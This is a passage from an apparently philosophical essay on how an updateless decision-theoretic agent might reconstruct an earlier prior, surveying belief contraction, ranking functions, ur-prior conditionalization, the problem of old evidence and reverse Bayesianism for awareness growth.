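This helps a late adopter that is almost certain of what it has learned. If it still has a credence of 0.0001 in heads, its opinions about what Omega would have done on heads are intact, and it could recover the rest from a record of its old credence in heads. But without a record, it can infer almost nothing from knowing that it used Jeffrey's rule. Weisberg points out that if each possibility has its own cell, the rule can lead from a given prior to practically any posterior. The order of several shifts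 can also affect the result, so the agent would have to undo the most recent one first.

### Giving up a belief

Some theories of belief change include an operation for giving up a belief, which looks like what a late adopter needs. The best known is the AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which represents an agent by the set of propositions it believes, including all their logical consequences. In *On the logic of theory change* (2016, a reprint of their 1985 paper), they study contraction, the removal of a proposition from this set. To contract by A is to stop believing A without coming to believe that A is false.

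The recovery postulate, one of the theory's axioms, requires that an agent that gives up A and then accepts A again regain all its original beliefs. The postulate follows from the Harper identity, which Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, uses to connect contraction with revision. Under this identity, the beliefs that survive contraction by A are those that the agent holds now and would still hold if it came to believe that A is false. Suppose the agent believes B. It then also believes that either A is false or B is true, and it would still believe this if it came to believe that A is false. This belief therefore survives the contraction, and when the agent accepts A again, the two together imply B.

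The recovery postulate is controversial because it can restore a belief without the evidence that supported it. Suppose a detective believes that a suspect was in Lyon, and so in France, solely because a witness said so. When she discovers that the witness made everything up, she stops believing that the suspect was in France. A passport stamp then shows that the suspect was in France. The postulate requires her to believe again that the suspect was in Lyon, although her only evidence for Lyon was the witness's lie.

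Even if the recovery postulate is right, it concerns giving up a belief and then relearning it, whereas a late adopter has learned something and wants to return to its earlier beliefs. Contraction doesn't guarantee that. Suppose one traveller believes that the ferry is running, and another believes only that it is running if the bridge is open. Both learn that the bridge is open, so both now believe that the bridge is open and the ferry is running. If the result of contraction depends only on their current beliefs, giving up the belief about the bridge will leave them with the same beliefs, so at least one of them will not return to her earlier beliefs. The recovery postulate doesn't determine which, because relearning that the bridge is open would restore their current beliefs from either starting point.

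The same gap appears when contraction is applied to credences. In Gärdenfors's account, an agent that gives up h ends with a mixture of its present credences and those it would have if it came to believe that h is false. This is the formula for candidate priors again, with the present credences as Q, the alternative ones as R, and L and 1 − L as the proportions. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Belief Contraction Using Argumentation* that the right proportions remain an open issue that the literature has largely ignored.

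### Ranking functions

Even an ordering of the possibilities from most to least believable does not keep enough information to make belief change reversible, as Hunter (2013) proves in *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change*. He calls belief change reversible if, for any state and anything the agent might learn about A, some further change of attitude towards A would return the agent to that state. The second change must concern only A because otherwise, he says, one could cheat by using information about the starting state to choose the change that leads back to it.

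His proof uses two agents whose different orderings become identical after both learn A. In the bridge and ferry example, both agents start out thinking that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running. The first finds the other three possibilities equally hard to believe. The second finds it hardest to believe that the bridge is closed and the ferry isn't running. After learning that the bridge is open, both rank the two open-bridge possibilities first, then a closed bridge with a running ferry, then a closed bridge without one. No single way of disbelieving that the bridge is open could restore both original orderings from this shared one.

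Spohn had already identified the problem in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*. When possibilities move up or down in an ordering, the gaps they leave close up, and nobody can tell afterwards where the gaps were. He solved this by using numbers. A ranking function gives each possibility a rank, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it, and at least one possibility has rank 0. A proposition's rank is the lowest rank of any possibility in which it is true, and the agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0.

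To learn A with firmness x, the agent shifts all the possibilities in which A is true by the same amount, so that the lowest has rank 0. It then shifts all the others by the same amount, so that the lowest of them has rank x. Here are Hunter's two agents with ranks attached, learning with firmness 1 that the bridge is open:

| Possibility | First agent before | First agent after | Second agent before | Second agent after |
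|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, ferry running | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge open, no ferry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge closed, ferry running | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge closed, no ferry | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both agents now order the possibilities the same way, but the ranks in the bottom row still differ. Each agent can return to its starting point by raising the open-bridge possibilities by 1 and lowering the closed-bridge ones by 1. *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (Spohn 2009) shows that, in general, evidence against A can cancel equally strong evidence for A.

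Contracting by a believed proposition A shifts the ranks so that A and its negation both have rank 0. An agent that was neutral about A before learning it can therefore return to its earlier state by contracting. Hunter's agents can't, because they started out disbelieving that the bridge was open, and contraction would only make them neutral about it. An agent that recorded how firmly it believed A can reverse the contraction by learning A again with that firmness.

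An agent can't recover its earlier ranks if it learned A with absolute certainty. Every possibility in which A is false then has an infinite rank, so the differences between those possibilities are lost, as they are when credences fall to 0. Spohn advises against treating ordinary information as absolutely certain. Ranks also aren't probabilities, so recovering them doesn't tell an agent how to value a policy. An agent neutral about Omega's coin would give heads and tails rank 0 each, whether its credence in heads had been 0.5 or 0.4. If the prize was $120, paying would be the better policy at 0.5 but refusing would be better at 0.4.

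### What the agent would have had to record

The record that an agent needs depends on how it learned.

| How the agent learned | What its present state preserves | What it needed to record |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization on E | Its old credences given E | Its old credence in E, and its old credences given that E is false |
| Conditionalization on evidence that refuted none of its hypotheses | Its posterior for each hypothesis | The likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis |
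| Jeffrey conditionalization with no cell going to 0 | Its credences given each cell | Its old credence in each cell, for every shift and in order |
| Ranking change with finite firmness | The differences in rank within A and within its negation | The proposition and the strength of the evidence, for every change |

The record for plain conditionalization can be very large. An agent with opinions about 30 yes-or-no questions spreads its credence over 2³⁰ combinations of answers, a little over a billion. Learning one answer eliminates half of them. Unless its credences follow a pattern that allows a shorter description, the agent would have to store about 537 million numbers to undo that one update. For the second row of the table, an agent that learned many things would need the likelihood of all its evidence taken together. The likelihoods of the separate pieces are enough only if the pieces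 are independent given each hypothesis.

The agent could instead keep the prior, along with a list of everything it has learned, and calculate its current credences whenever it needs them. Meacham discusses such rules in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, partly because they let an agent correct its mistakes. If someone updated wrongly on Monday and received more evidence on Tuesday, she has to conditionalize the credences she had before Monday on both days' evidence, because conditionalizing Monday's faulty credences on Tuesday's evidence wouldn't repair the error. With the prior and the list, an agent could also return to an earlier standpoint by leaving out whatever it learned later.

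## What an agent's ur-prior could be

A late adopter that can't recover its old credences could instead look for a function that was never updated on its evidence. Bayesians call such a function an ur-prior, and Titelbaum (2024) calls it a hypothetical prior. It encodes how an agent should respond to any body of evidence, including one smaller than the agent's own.

### Ur-prior conditionalization

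Meacham traces the idea back to the 1950s and calls the associated rule ur-prior conditionalization. If an agent has the ur-prior up and its total present evidence is E, its credence in any proposition A should be

cr(A) = up(A given E)

An agent using ordinary conditionalization starts from its latest credences and conditionalizes on what it has just learned. With ur-prior conditionalization, it instead starts from its ur-prior every time and conditionalizes on everything it now knows.

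The two rules give different results when an agent loses evidence. Suppose someone learns that a fair coin landed heads and later forgets the result. Ordinary conditionalization would keep her credence in heads at 1 forever. The new rule returns it to 0.5, because the result is no longer part of her evidence.

A late adopter wants to set aside some of its evidence deliberately, as the forgetful person does by accident. Let T be the proposition that Omega's coin landed tails, and B the rest of what the agent knows. Its present credence in any proposition A is up(A given B and T), where up is its ur-prior. To judge policies, it could use up(A given B) instead. It wouldn't have to reverse any update, because up still contains the credences that conditionalization discards. But this works only if the agent has an ur-prior and can find out what it is.

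Meacham distinguishes three accounts of what an ur-prior is, each with two forms. On a "bare" account, the ur-prior doesn't have to meet any further standard of rationality. On a "loaded" account, it also has to satisfy whatever other norms apply to credences, such as David Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, under that principle, an agent that knows a coin's chance of landing heads, and nothing about how it landed, should have a credence in heads equal to that chance.

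### First credences

On the simplest account, an agent's ur-prior is the set of credences it started with. An agent that began with a credence of 0.5 in heads should still use 0.5, however much it has learned since.

Some agents never had first credences, such as Meacham's immortal subjects who have always existed, and the bare rule doesn't constrain them. It also doesn't constrain an agent whose first credences broke the laws of probability, such as one that began with a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.7 in tails, because its conditional credences are undefined. A person's first credences, if she had any, were the ones she had as an infant, before she had heard of coins.

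An agent can also come into existence already knowing things. Meacham describes a robot that is switched on with E programmed into its memory. Its first credence in E is 1, and wiping its memory later wouldn't change what that first credence was. If E is the fact that Omega's coin landed tails, the robot will still be certain of tails after going back to its first credences.

On the loaded version, the agent uses the rational function that best fits its first credences. This corrects foolish starting points, and an agent that had no first credences may use any rational function, since all of them fit equally well. But the account is incomplete until someone explains how to measure fit, and two functions may fit equally well. Meacham would like a rule that meets three conditions in such a case:

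1. The agent has to stay with one of the tied functions over time.
2. An agent that has made a mistake can still comply with the rule afterwards.
3. No arbitrary tie-breaker favours one function over the other.

He shows that no rule can meet all three conditions, and calls this the Quantifier Problem. He is inclined to give up either the first or the third.

Giving up either the first or the third condition causes trouble for a late adopter. Suppose an agent began with a credence of 0.5 in heads for a coin whose chances it didn't know, and the further norms permit only 0.4 or 0.6. If the prize on heads is $120, the policy of paying $100 on tails is worth −$12 at 0.4 and +$32 at 0.6. Without the first condition, the agent could use 0.6 before the flip and switch to 0.4 once it sees tails. Without the third, it has a single answer but can't explain why that answer is right.

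### Any function that fits

On the functional account, an ur-prior is any function f such that, at every time, the agent's credences equal f conditional on the evidence it has at that time. The agent complies with the rule if such a function exists, and the function doesn't have to be anything in the agent's mind. The account assumes no more than standard Bayesianism does, and Meacham considers even the bare version strictly better than conditionalization, provided that agents start out with no evidence.

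A late adopter may find that too many functions fit. If an agent has always been certain of E, then for every x greater than 0 and at most 1, some fitting function assigns E the value x. This value is the weight L from the construction of candidate priors, and it is equally unconstrained here.

The agent's history can narrow the choice. If the agent was once uncertain about E, f must also match the credences it had then. As long as the agent has only gained evidence, its earliest credences fix the relative weights of all the possibilities that its earliest evidence left open, and leave everything else undetermined. So an agent that remembers those credences gets them back from the functional account, but it could have used them without the account.

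If the agent once updated wrongly, there may be no single function that fits its whole history, and then it has no ur-prior. The same can happen if it changes its credences without new evidence, for example because it has thought of a new theory.

The loaded version allows only rational functions as ur-priors, which helps when the norms of rationality bear on the question. Suppose an agent has known from its first moment that a fair coin landed tails. The Principal Principle still requires f to give heads a value of 1/2, given only that the coin was fair. But the principle doesn't settle how likely the agent was to meet Omega rather than No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for refusing Omega. Without that probability, the agent can't tell whether paying was the better policy.

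### Present evidential standards

On Meacham's third account, the ur-prior represents the agent's evidential standards, which are roughly what the agent finds plausible apart from any evidence. These standards depend only on the agent's present state of mind. Meacham leaves open what they consist in, but they could be the agent's dispositions to form credences, its beliefs about what credences it should have, or its intentions.

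The bare version has problems whether an agent's standards are dispositions or beliefs. If they are dispositions, the rule is trivial, because it requires agents to adopt the credences they are disposed to adopt. If they are beliefs about what one should believe, some agents have none, and others have only a loose collection of maxims that don't amount to a probability function. The loaded version replaces the agent's standards with the closest rational fit, so it needs a measure of fit and faces the Quantifier Problem again. Meacham still thinks the loaded version is the most promising of the six, since only it can answer all eight complaints about conditionalization that he considers.

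This account suits a late adopter that has no records, because the agent can ask now what it should believe if it had only evidence B. If it is unsure, it can average over the possible answers, just as it could average over the credences it might have started with. Even an agent that has always known the coin landed tails can have standards that give tails a probability below 1.

But an agent's standards can change, which Meacham counts in the account's favour. Someone choosing between two theories that fit the data equally well may come to care more about simplicity and less about unification, and it seems reasonable for her credences to shift accordingly. Meacham doesn't propose a rule for how standards should change, and suggests there may not be one.

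A late adopter's standards may already have changed because of the evidence it wants to set aside. Suppose an agent meets several swindlers and comes to find trick coins inherently plausible. When it later reconstructs a prior, it leaves the swindlers out of its evidence, but the standards they changed still lower its credence in heads. The agent may be unable to tell that this has happened.

How much this matters depends on why the agent is reconstructing a prior. If it wants to do what it would earlier have committed itself to doing, it needs the standards it had at the time. If it wants to judge policies without relying on the coin's outcome, its present standards are a reasonable choice, and it has more reason to act on them than on old standards it now rejects.

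The bare versions of the three accounts give different results for agents with different histories:

| The agent's history | First credences | Functional account | Evidential standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was once uncertain about the coin and has always updated correctly | One prior | Many, but all agree on what its first evidence left open | One prior, if its standards are coherent |
| It has known the outcome from its first moment | One prior, which is already certain of tails | Infinitely many | One prior, which may be uncertain |
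| It once updated wrongly | One prior, which the mistake doesn't affect | Often none | One prior, if the mistake didn't change its standards |
| It has changed its mind about what is plausible | One prior, which reflects its first view | Often none | One prior, which reflects its new view |

### Whose initial credences?

The same question arises for the "initial credences" by which cohesive decision theory ranks policies. Meacham considers three ways to read that phrase.

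Read literally, an agent's initial credences are the first credences it had. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because he sees no reason to prefer an agent's first credences to, say, its last. He prefers to read them as ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think these are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ between agents. Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him a third reading, on which they are the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Meacham compares the resulting theory to ideal observer theories in ethics, and adds that one could also use the ideal subject's initial utilities.

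The readings disagree about an agent that came into existence knowing that Omega's fair coin had landed tails. If the ur-prior is the agent's literal first credence, heads gets 0, so paying has no value and the agent refuses. If the ur-prior is one that satisfies the Principal Principle, heads gets 1/2 given that the coin was fair, so the agent pays. The ideal-subject reading could go either way. If the agent's "situation" includes what it knew at the start, the ideal subject also started out knowing the outcome and would refuse.

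Meacham claims that an agent never expected any riches if its first credences already included what is in both of Newcomb's boxes. This is true of the agent's actual first credences, but an ur-prior that doesn't include the contents of the boxes could favour leaving the $1,000 even if the agent never expected riches. An agent that adopts the ur-prior reading therefore can't justify its choice by what it once hoped to gain.

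The ur-prior reading also leaves open which of Meacham's three accounts to choose. As he points out in his later paper, all three accounts imply that an agent with no evidence should have credences equal to its ur-prior. On some views of evidence, such as Lewis's, an agent always has some evidence, because its evidence includes its present experiences and memories. "The credences I would have with no evidence" may then describe a condition the agent could never be in.

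### The problem of old evidence

A narrower question is what the agent would have believed without one particular piece of evidence. Philosophers of science have worked on this question since 1980, when Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence.

Glymour's best-known case is about Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, shifts slightly over time, and Newtonian physics couldn't account for all of the shift. Astronomers put the unexplained part at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. In 1915, Einstein found that general relativity predicted 43. Physicists have treated this as some of the strongest evidence for the theory, although the shift had been known for decades. Eells lists two other examples from Glymour, in which earlier astronomical observations supported Copernicus's theory and Kepler's second and third laws supported Newton's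 theory of gravitation.

Bayesians usually say that evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). But if the agent already knows E, then P(E) = 1 and the two are equal:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

So on this definition, nothing an agent already knows can support anything. To avoid this result, Bayesians need credences from which E has been removed. A late adopter also needs such credences, but wants to use them to judge policies.

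### The counterfactual reply

In 1984, Colin Howson proposed using the credences the agent would have if it didn't know E but knew everything else it does. On his proposal, E supports H if learning E would raise the agent's credence in H from what it would be without E. This works well when H is a hypothesis about a coin's bias and E is the results of a series of tosses, since H determines how likely those results were.

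Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, gives several reasons why it is often hard to recover the credences an agent would have without evidence E. The agent's other knowledge may imply E, so deleting E alone isn't enough. Going back to the credences the agent had just before it learned E doesn't always help either, because its confidence in E may have grown too gradually for there to be such a moment. And without E, the hypothesis might never have occurred to anyone. Xu, in *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas*, also doubts that one can determine either the counterfactual background knowledge or the counterfactual credences.

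In the case of Omega's coin, the words "if I hadn't known" don't specify which alternative the agent should consider. Omega might not yet have told it that the coin landed tails, in which case its credence in heads would have been 1/2. Or the coin might have landed heads and Omega might have said so, in which case its credence in heads would have been 1.

Even when it is clear what the agent would have believed, those beliefs can be the wrong prior to use. Maher (1996), in *Subjective and Objective Confirmation*, imagines a Mr. Schreiber, who writes popular novels and takes their popularity as evidence that they are important contributions to literature. If he didn't know they were popular, he might not regard popularity as evidence of importance.

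Suppose that, popularity aside, Schreiber has a credence of 0.5 that his work is important. By his present standards, important novels like his have a 60% chance of becoming popular and unimportant ones a 20% chance. Learning that his work is popular then raises his credence that it is important to 0.75. An unsuccessful Schreiber might instead think that both kinds of novel have a 40% chance of becoming popular, so that learning of his work's popularity would leave his credence at 0.5. Both versions of him have a prior credence of 0.4 that his work will become popular, and they disagree only about whether popularity is evidence of importance.

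Schreiber gets the second set of credences if he asks what he would have believed without his success, and the first if he asks what his present standards support without that evidence. A late adopter faces the same choice, because taking away a piece of knowledge may also change how the agent would have reasoned. Without that knowledge, it might have held standards that it now considers mistaken. It also can't defend the credences it would have had by appealing to loyalty to its past, because it never actually had them.

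### Historical credences

Another way to remove E is to use credences that the agent actually had before learning it. If these are its credences just before it learned E, the result depends on the order in which it learned things. Suppose H is the hypothesis that at least one of two fair coins landed heads. The agent's credence in H starts at 3/4. It rises to 1 when the agent learns that the first coin landed heads, and stays there when the agent learns that the second did too. On this method, then, the first coin supports H and the second doesn't. If the agent had looked at the second coin first, the second would have supported H and the first wouldn't have.

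Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson avoid this by going back further. As Meacham presents their proposal, one starts with the credences cr₀ that the agent had before it received any evidence relevant to H. The context in which someone asks the question then determines which relevant evidence to treat as background. Call that background B. E supports H if

cr₀(H given B and E) > cr₀(H given B)

With nothing in the background, each coin raises the credence in H from 3/4 to 1, whichever one the agent saw first.

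A late adopter could use the same method. It would start with its credences from before it had any relevant evidence, conditionalize them on the information it wants to keep, and judge policies by the resulting credences. For Monday's coin, cr₀ could be its credences from the week before, and B could be the rules of Omega's game. This gives heads a credence of 1/2 without asking what the agent would have believed in another possible world.

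The method fails for an agent that had relevant evidence from the start, because it has no suitable cr₀. To solve this, Meacham replaces cr₀ with an ur-prior. On the functional account, infinitely many ur-priors still fit an agent that has always known E. Evidential standards can provide a single one, so an agent that adopts the method late and has no credences from before it had the evidence must rely on its present view of what is plausible.

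### Howson's change of mind

In *Putting on the Garber Style*, Howson (2017) gives up the counterfactual reply. He argues that it is incoherent for a subjective Bayesian, because an agent's subjective probabilities must reflect what it actually believes. An agent that knows E but makes forecasts using a credence in E below 1 expects to score worse than if it used 1.

This objection doesn't rule out a reconstructed prior, because the late adopter doesn't use it to make forecasts. But Howson's argument means the agent can't describe its reconstructed prior as its present opinion, so it needs another account of where the numbers come from.

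Howson himself turned to objective Bayesianism, on which a probability measures how plausible one proposition is given another, whatever anyone happens to believe. Let M be Mercury's shift, C the other relevant knowledge of the time, and p the prior probability of general relativity given C. The theory predicts M, so M has a probability of 1 given the theory. Howson treats Newtonian physics as the only serious rival and gives M a very small probability ε on that assumption. Then

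P(M given C) = p + ε(1 − p)

This is below 1 even though everyone knew M. M was much more likely under general relativity than under Newtonian physics, so it strongly supports general relativity for any p that isn't tiny. Howson therefore doesn't try to give p an exact value, and he doubts that anyone could.

That is enough to show that M supports the theory, but a late adopter may need to know p. Suppose Omega bases its offer on Mercury instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if M is true, and it would have paid $120 if M had been false to any agent that it predicted would pay. Taking ε to be 0.001 gives these results:

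| Prior probability of general relativity | Its probability after M | Prior probability of M | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.101 | +$97.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.501 | +$9.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.900 | −$78.02 |

The agents in all three rows end up almost certain of general relativity, but the one in the last row should refuse to pay. Bayesians often answer the worry that priors are arbitrary by saying that differences between them shrink as evidence accumulates. *Degrees of belief as basis for scientific reasoning* (2012) points out that this doesn't help with the problem of old evidence, because the proposed solutions still rely on the agent's first credences. It also doesn't help a late adopter, which is trying to reason from a point before the evidence made those differences unimportant.

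### Learning what a theory implies

Some philosophers have tried to solve the problem without removing E. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that what raises confidence in a theory is discovering that it implies E. Einstein knew about Mercury's orbit before he discovered in 1915 that his theory accounted for it. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson developed this approach in 2015. They consider two claims, first that H satisfactorily explains E, and second that H's nearest competitor does. Howson reports that they show, without assuming any particular value for P(E), that learning the first claim raises the probability of H under four conditions.

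Howson objects that in the Mercury case the orbit itself confirmed the theory, not a fact about what the theory implies. Even if Hartmann and Fitelson are right, their solution won't help a late adopter, because it avoids the need to say how likely E was beforehand. The agent needs that probability to value a policy that depends on E.

Sprenger combines Garber's idea with counterfactual credences. Let T be the theory and R the claim that T implies E. He shows that learning R raises the probability of T, even when E is already known, under three conditions:

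1. If T is true and implies E, then E is certain.
2. If T is false, it makes no difference to the probability of E whether T implies it, and that probability is above 0.
3. If T is true but doesn't imply E, then E isn't too likely. Its probability has to be below the odds of R given T, divided by the odds of R given that T is false.

He defends the second condition with the example of Steven, whose employer has refused him leave for a ski trip. If Steven now says that he would have bought a new winter jacket for the trip, this gives us no reason to change our minds about whether he will buy one.

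Suppose T has a prior probability of 0.2, and R, the claim that T implies E, has a probability of 0.5 whether or not T is true. If T is true, E is certain when R is true and has a probability of 0.3 when R is false. If T is false, E has a probability of 0.1 regardless of R. Given E alone, T has a probability of about 0.62. Given both E and R, it has a probability of about 0.71.

Sprenger takes these credences from an imagined scientist who understands the theories well but reasons imperfectly and doesn't know the whole observational record, rather than from the agent with E deleted. He thinks that scientists routinely make such judgments when they assess evidence, and often agree about them. The imagined scientist resembles Whitcomb's ideal subject but is deliberately less than ideal. This approach lets the late adopter estimate how likely E was without examining its own history, but it may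 then be acting on credences it never held.

Garber's approach is also relevant to the version of Omega's game that uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The laws of probability give every logical or mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an ordinary ur-prior can't be uncertain about the digit on any body of evidence. Garber avoided this by treating claims like "T implies E" as simple sentences whose internal structure the agent ignores. He proved that an agent can then consistently have credences between 0 and 1 in all such claims that aren't trivial. Howson calls this "selective blindness", since the agent would see the incoherence if it looked at what the sentences mean. An agent that wants to judge policies as if it hadn't calculated the digit needs some selective blindness. But consistency alone allows it to have a credence of 0.5 or 0.01 that the digit is even, and the choice can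 determine whether it pays.

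## Which knowledge to remove and which to keep

A late adopter could set aside what it has observed, such as how a coin landed, and what it has worked out by reasoning, such as a digit of π. It could also set aside possibilities it has thought of since the time of the earlier prior, and its knowledge of who and where it is. It has to decide about each kind separately, because removing one and keeping another can reverse the recommendation.

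### Four kinds of knowledge

The agent has to decide which observed facts to set aside. Suppose Omega's prize is $120 and, after the coin has landed tails, the agent reads in a laboratory report that this coin lands heads one time in ten. If the agent sets aside both the result and the report, its credence in heads is 1/2 and the policy of paying $100 on tails is worth $10. If it sets aside only the result, its credence in heads is 0.1 and the policy is worth −$78. The agent should set aside the report too if it wants to honour the commitment it would have made before the flip, because it hadn't read the report then. If it only wants to keep the outcome from influencing its choice, it has no reason to ignore the report.

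An agent can remove every observation and still keep the results of its reasoning. Suppose Omega plays its usual game with the thousandth decimal digit of π instead of a coin, and an odd digit counts as tails. The agent has calculated that the digit is 9. If it removes everything it has observed but keeps what it can work out, it is still certain that the digit is odd, so it refuses to pay. If it also sets aside the calculation and gives odd and even a credence of 1/2 each, it pays, as it would for a fair coin.

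The game of Chicken shows how conceiving of a new possibility can change which policy is best. In the version that Macé and colleagues use, Alice loses 10 units in a crash, 1 if she swerves while her opponent holds course, and nothing if he swerves. A sane opponent predicts her policy perfectly and holds course only if she would swerve. If Alice has never thought of a crazy opponent, who holds course whatever she does, she expects to lose nothing by always holding course. Once she has thought of one and given him a prior credence of p, her expected loss from that policy is 10 × p, so swerving is better if p is above 1/10.

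An agent can also set aside its knowledge of which agent it is, even when it knows everything about the world. Suppose Omega makes two copies of an agent, each of which cares only about its own money, and puts them in separate rooms. Omega asks the copy in room 1 for $100, and if that copy pays, Omega gives the copy in room 2 $10,000. The copy in room 1 knows all this and which room it is in, so paying is worth −$100 to it. If it instead chooses behind a veil of ignorance, setting aside only the knowledge of which copy it is and giving itself an even chance of being either, paying is worth $4,950.

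### Open-minded and closed-minded agents

Macé and colleagues propose an agent that sets aside its observations but keeps the possibilities it has conceived of. Its open-minded prior consists of the credences it now thinks it should have had at time 0 over all the possibilities it can now conceive of. Each time it conceives of a new possibility, it sets a new prior, re-ranks the policies that fit what it has already done, and follows the best one from then on. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its old plan.

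Suppose Alice first considers that her opponent might be crazy when she sees the opponent hold course. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of opponent equal credence, she loses 5 on average by holding course and 1 by swerving. Alice swerves if she is open-minded and holds course if she is closed-minded.

If Alice thinks the right prior for a crazy opponent was 0.05, she loses only 0.5 on average by holding course, so she holds course even if she is open-minded. When her opponent doesn't swerve, she can infer that he is crazy, because a sane opponent would have foreseen her policy and swerved. But an updateless agent doesn't use what it sees to rank policies, so she still holds course and crashes. Being open-minded lets her take account of the possibility of crazy opponents, but not respond to evidence that she is facing one.

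Closed-minded agents never have to revise a plan, but they may stay committed to one they made without considering something important. Sometimes they can't follow their plan at all, as when a player plans a move in a board game and then discovers a rule that forbids it. Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded agent could then follow the closest plan that is still possible, or be open-minded only in such cases.

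They prefer open-mindedness but list reasons an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. It might want to save computation, or fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Other agents might also treat an open-minded agent differently, as a sane opponent would if he could bluff Alice into swerving.

Alice might work out what her credences should have been by applying a principle of indifference, or by thinking about the evolutionary processes that shape the opponents she is likely to meet. Her observation also doesn't determine which new possibility occurs to her. Macé and colleagues note that she might instead have thought of the possibility that her opponent really swerved and her senses deceived her.

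### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that would narrow the choice. They call it reverse Bayesianism. If an agent becomes aware of new possibilities and learns nothing else, the ratio between its credences in any two incompatible possibilities it already knew should stay the same:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the rule in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* with a cinemagoer who doesn't know what is showing. She thinks the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and she has considered only thrillers and comedies. When it occurs to her that the film could be a drama, her set of possibilities expands. When it occurs to her that the language could be easy or difficult, her existing possibilities divide into finer ones, which philosophers call refinement. In both cases, the rule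 requires her to keep thinking German is twice as likely as French.

This would make things much easier for a late adopter. Suppose an agent reconstructs a prior of 0.8 for meeting Omega and 0.2 for meeting No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. Then it thinks of a third predictor, who rewards nobody. If it gives that predictor a credence of 0.1, the rule reduces the other two credences to 0.72 and 0.18. Being a payer is now worth $3,564 and being a refuser $1,800, so being a payer is still better. The agent wouldn't need to decide how likely the third predictor was, because the comparison depends only on the ratio of the other two credences.

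In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) gives two examples that pose problems for the rule. In the first, a guest in Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. She thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob, a tenant, or his landlord, who also lives there. Then it occurs to her that there could be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then it occurs to him that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

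Suppose each of them gives the new possibility the same credence as the one it most resembles:

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord singing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bob singing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Another tenant singing | not considered | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails, showing a lion | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails, showing Stonehenge | not considered | 1/4 |

The guest keeps the ratio between the landlord and Bob but now thinks a tenant is twice as likely as the landlord. The person with the coin keeps the ratio between heads and tails but now thinks heads is twice as likely as a lion. Both responses seem reasonable. Reverse Bayesianism would require each of them to keep both ratios, which is possible only if the new possibility gets credence 0.

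Since the two cases have the same form, Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could pick out the right ratio in each. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested keeping a ratio only when the new possibilities don't favour one side of it over the other. She shows that this restriction works in the flat case but would require the person with the coin to think tails more likely than heads if he gave Stonehenge any credence at all.

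Mahtani explains this by arguing that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend of the household would be astonished. If Mahtani is right, a late adopter that thinks of a new possibility can sometimes estimate its earlier attitude by asking how surprised it would have been. She doesn't claim that her explanation covers radically new concepts, towards which the agent may have had no earlier attitude.

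Steele and Stefánsson's own counterexamples involve new possibilities that bear on the old ones. In one, a man whose partner claimed to be working late sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that they could be planning a surprise party for him. An affair now seems less likely to him relative to an innocent friendship, although he has seen nothing new.

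Refinement can have the same effect. When the cinemagoer realizes that the film's language could be easy or difficult, she recalls that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and infers that the language is probably easy. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller than that it is a comedy. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no clear boundary between the credences that a new possibility affects and those it does not.

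Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save the rule by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first works out how its old propositions correspond to its new ones, then extends its credences. This lets a reformulated version of reverse Bayesianism handle cases like Mahtani's. But the agent must still choose the correspondence, and Roussos offers only a partial proposal for choosing it, which is that the agent should disturb its earlier reasoning as little as possible. A late adopter would therefore still have to make a judgment before applying the rule.

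Another approach is to suppose that the old prior already included a catch-all proposition, such as "something else", covering whatever the agent hadn't thought of. This could settle Alice's choice. If she had given a total credence of 0.05 to all the kinds of opponent she couldn't describe, a crazy one could get no more than that, and she would hold course. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all, because it would have to grasp the full range of possibilities to know what was left over. De Canson disagrees with this kind of objection in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth as an increase in one's capacity to tell possibilities apart. Even if she is right, an agent can't recover a credence in "something else" that it never assigned.

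### Why awareness growth constrains credences less than evidence

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives a counterexample that closely resembles an open-minded prior. Someone thinks her friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals, and gives each of the four positions a credence of 1/4. She now thinks Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, which breaks the rule. Pettigrew thinks this can be reasonable, because she would have divided her credence this way if she had known of all four positions from the start.

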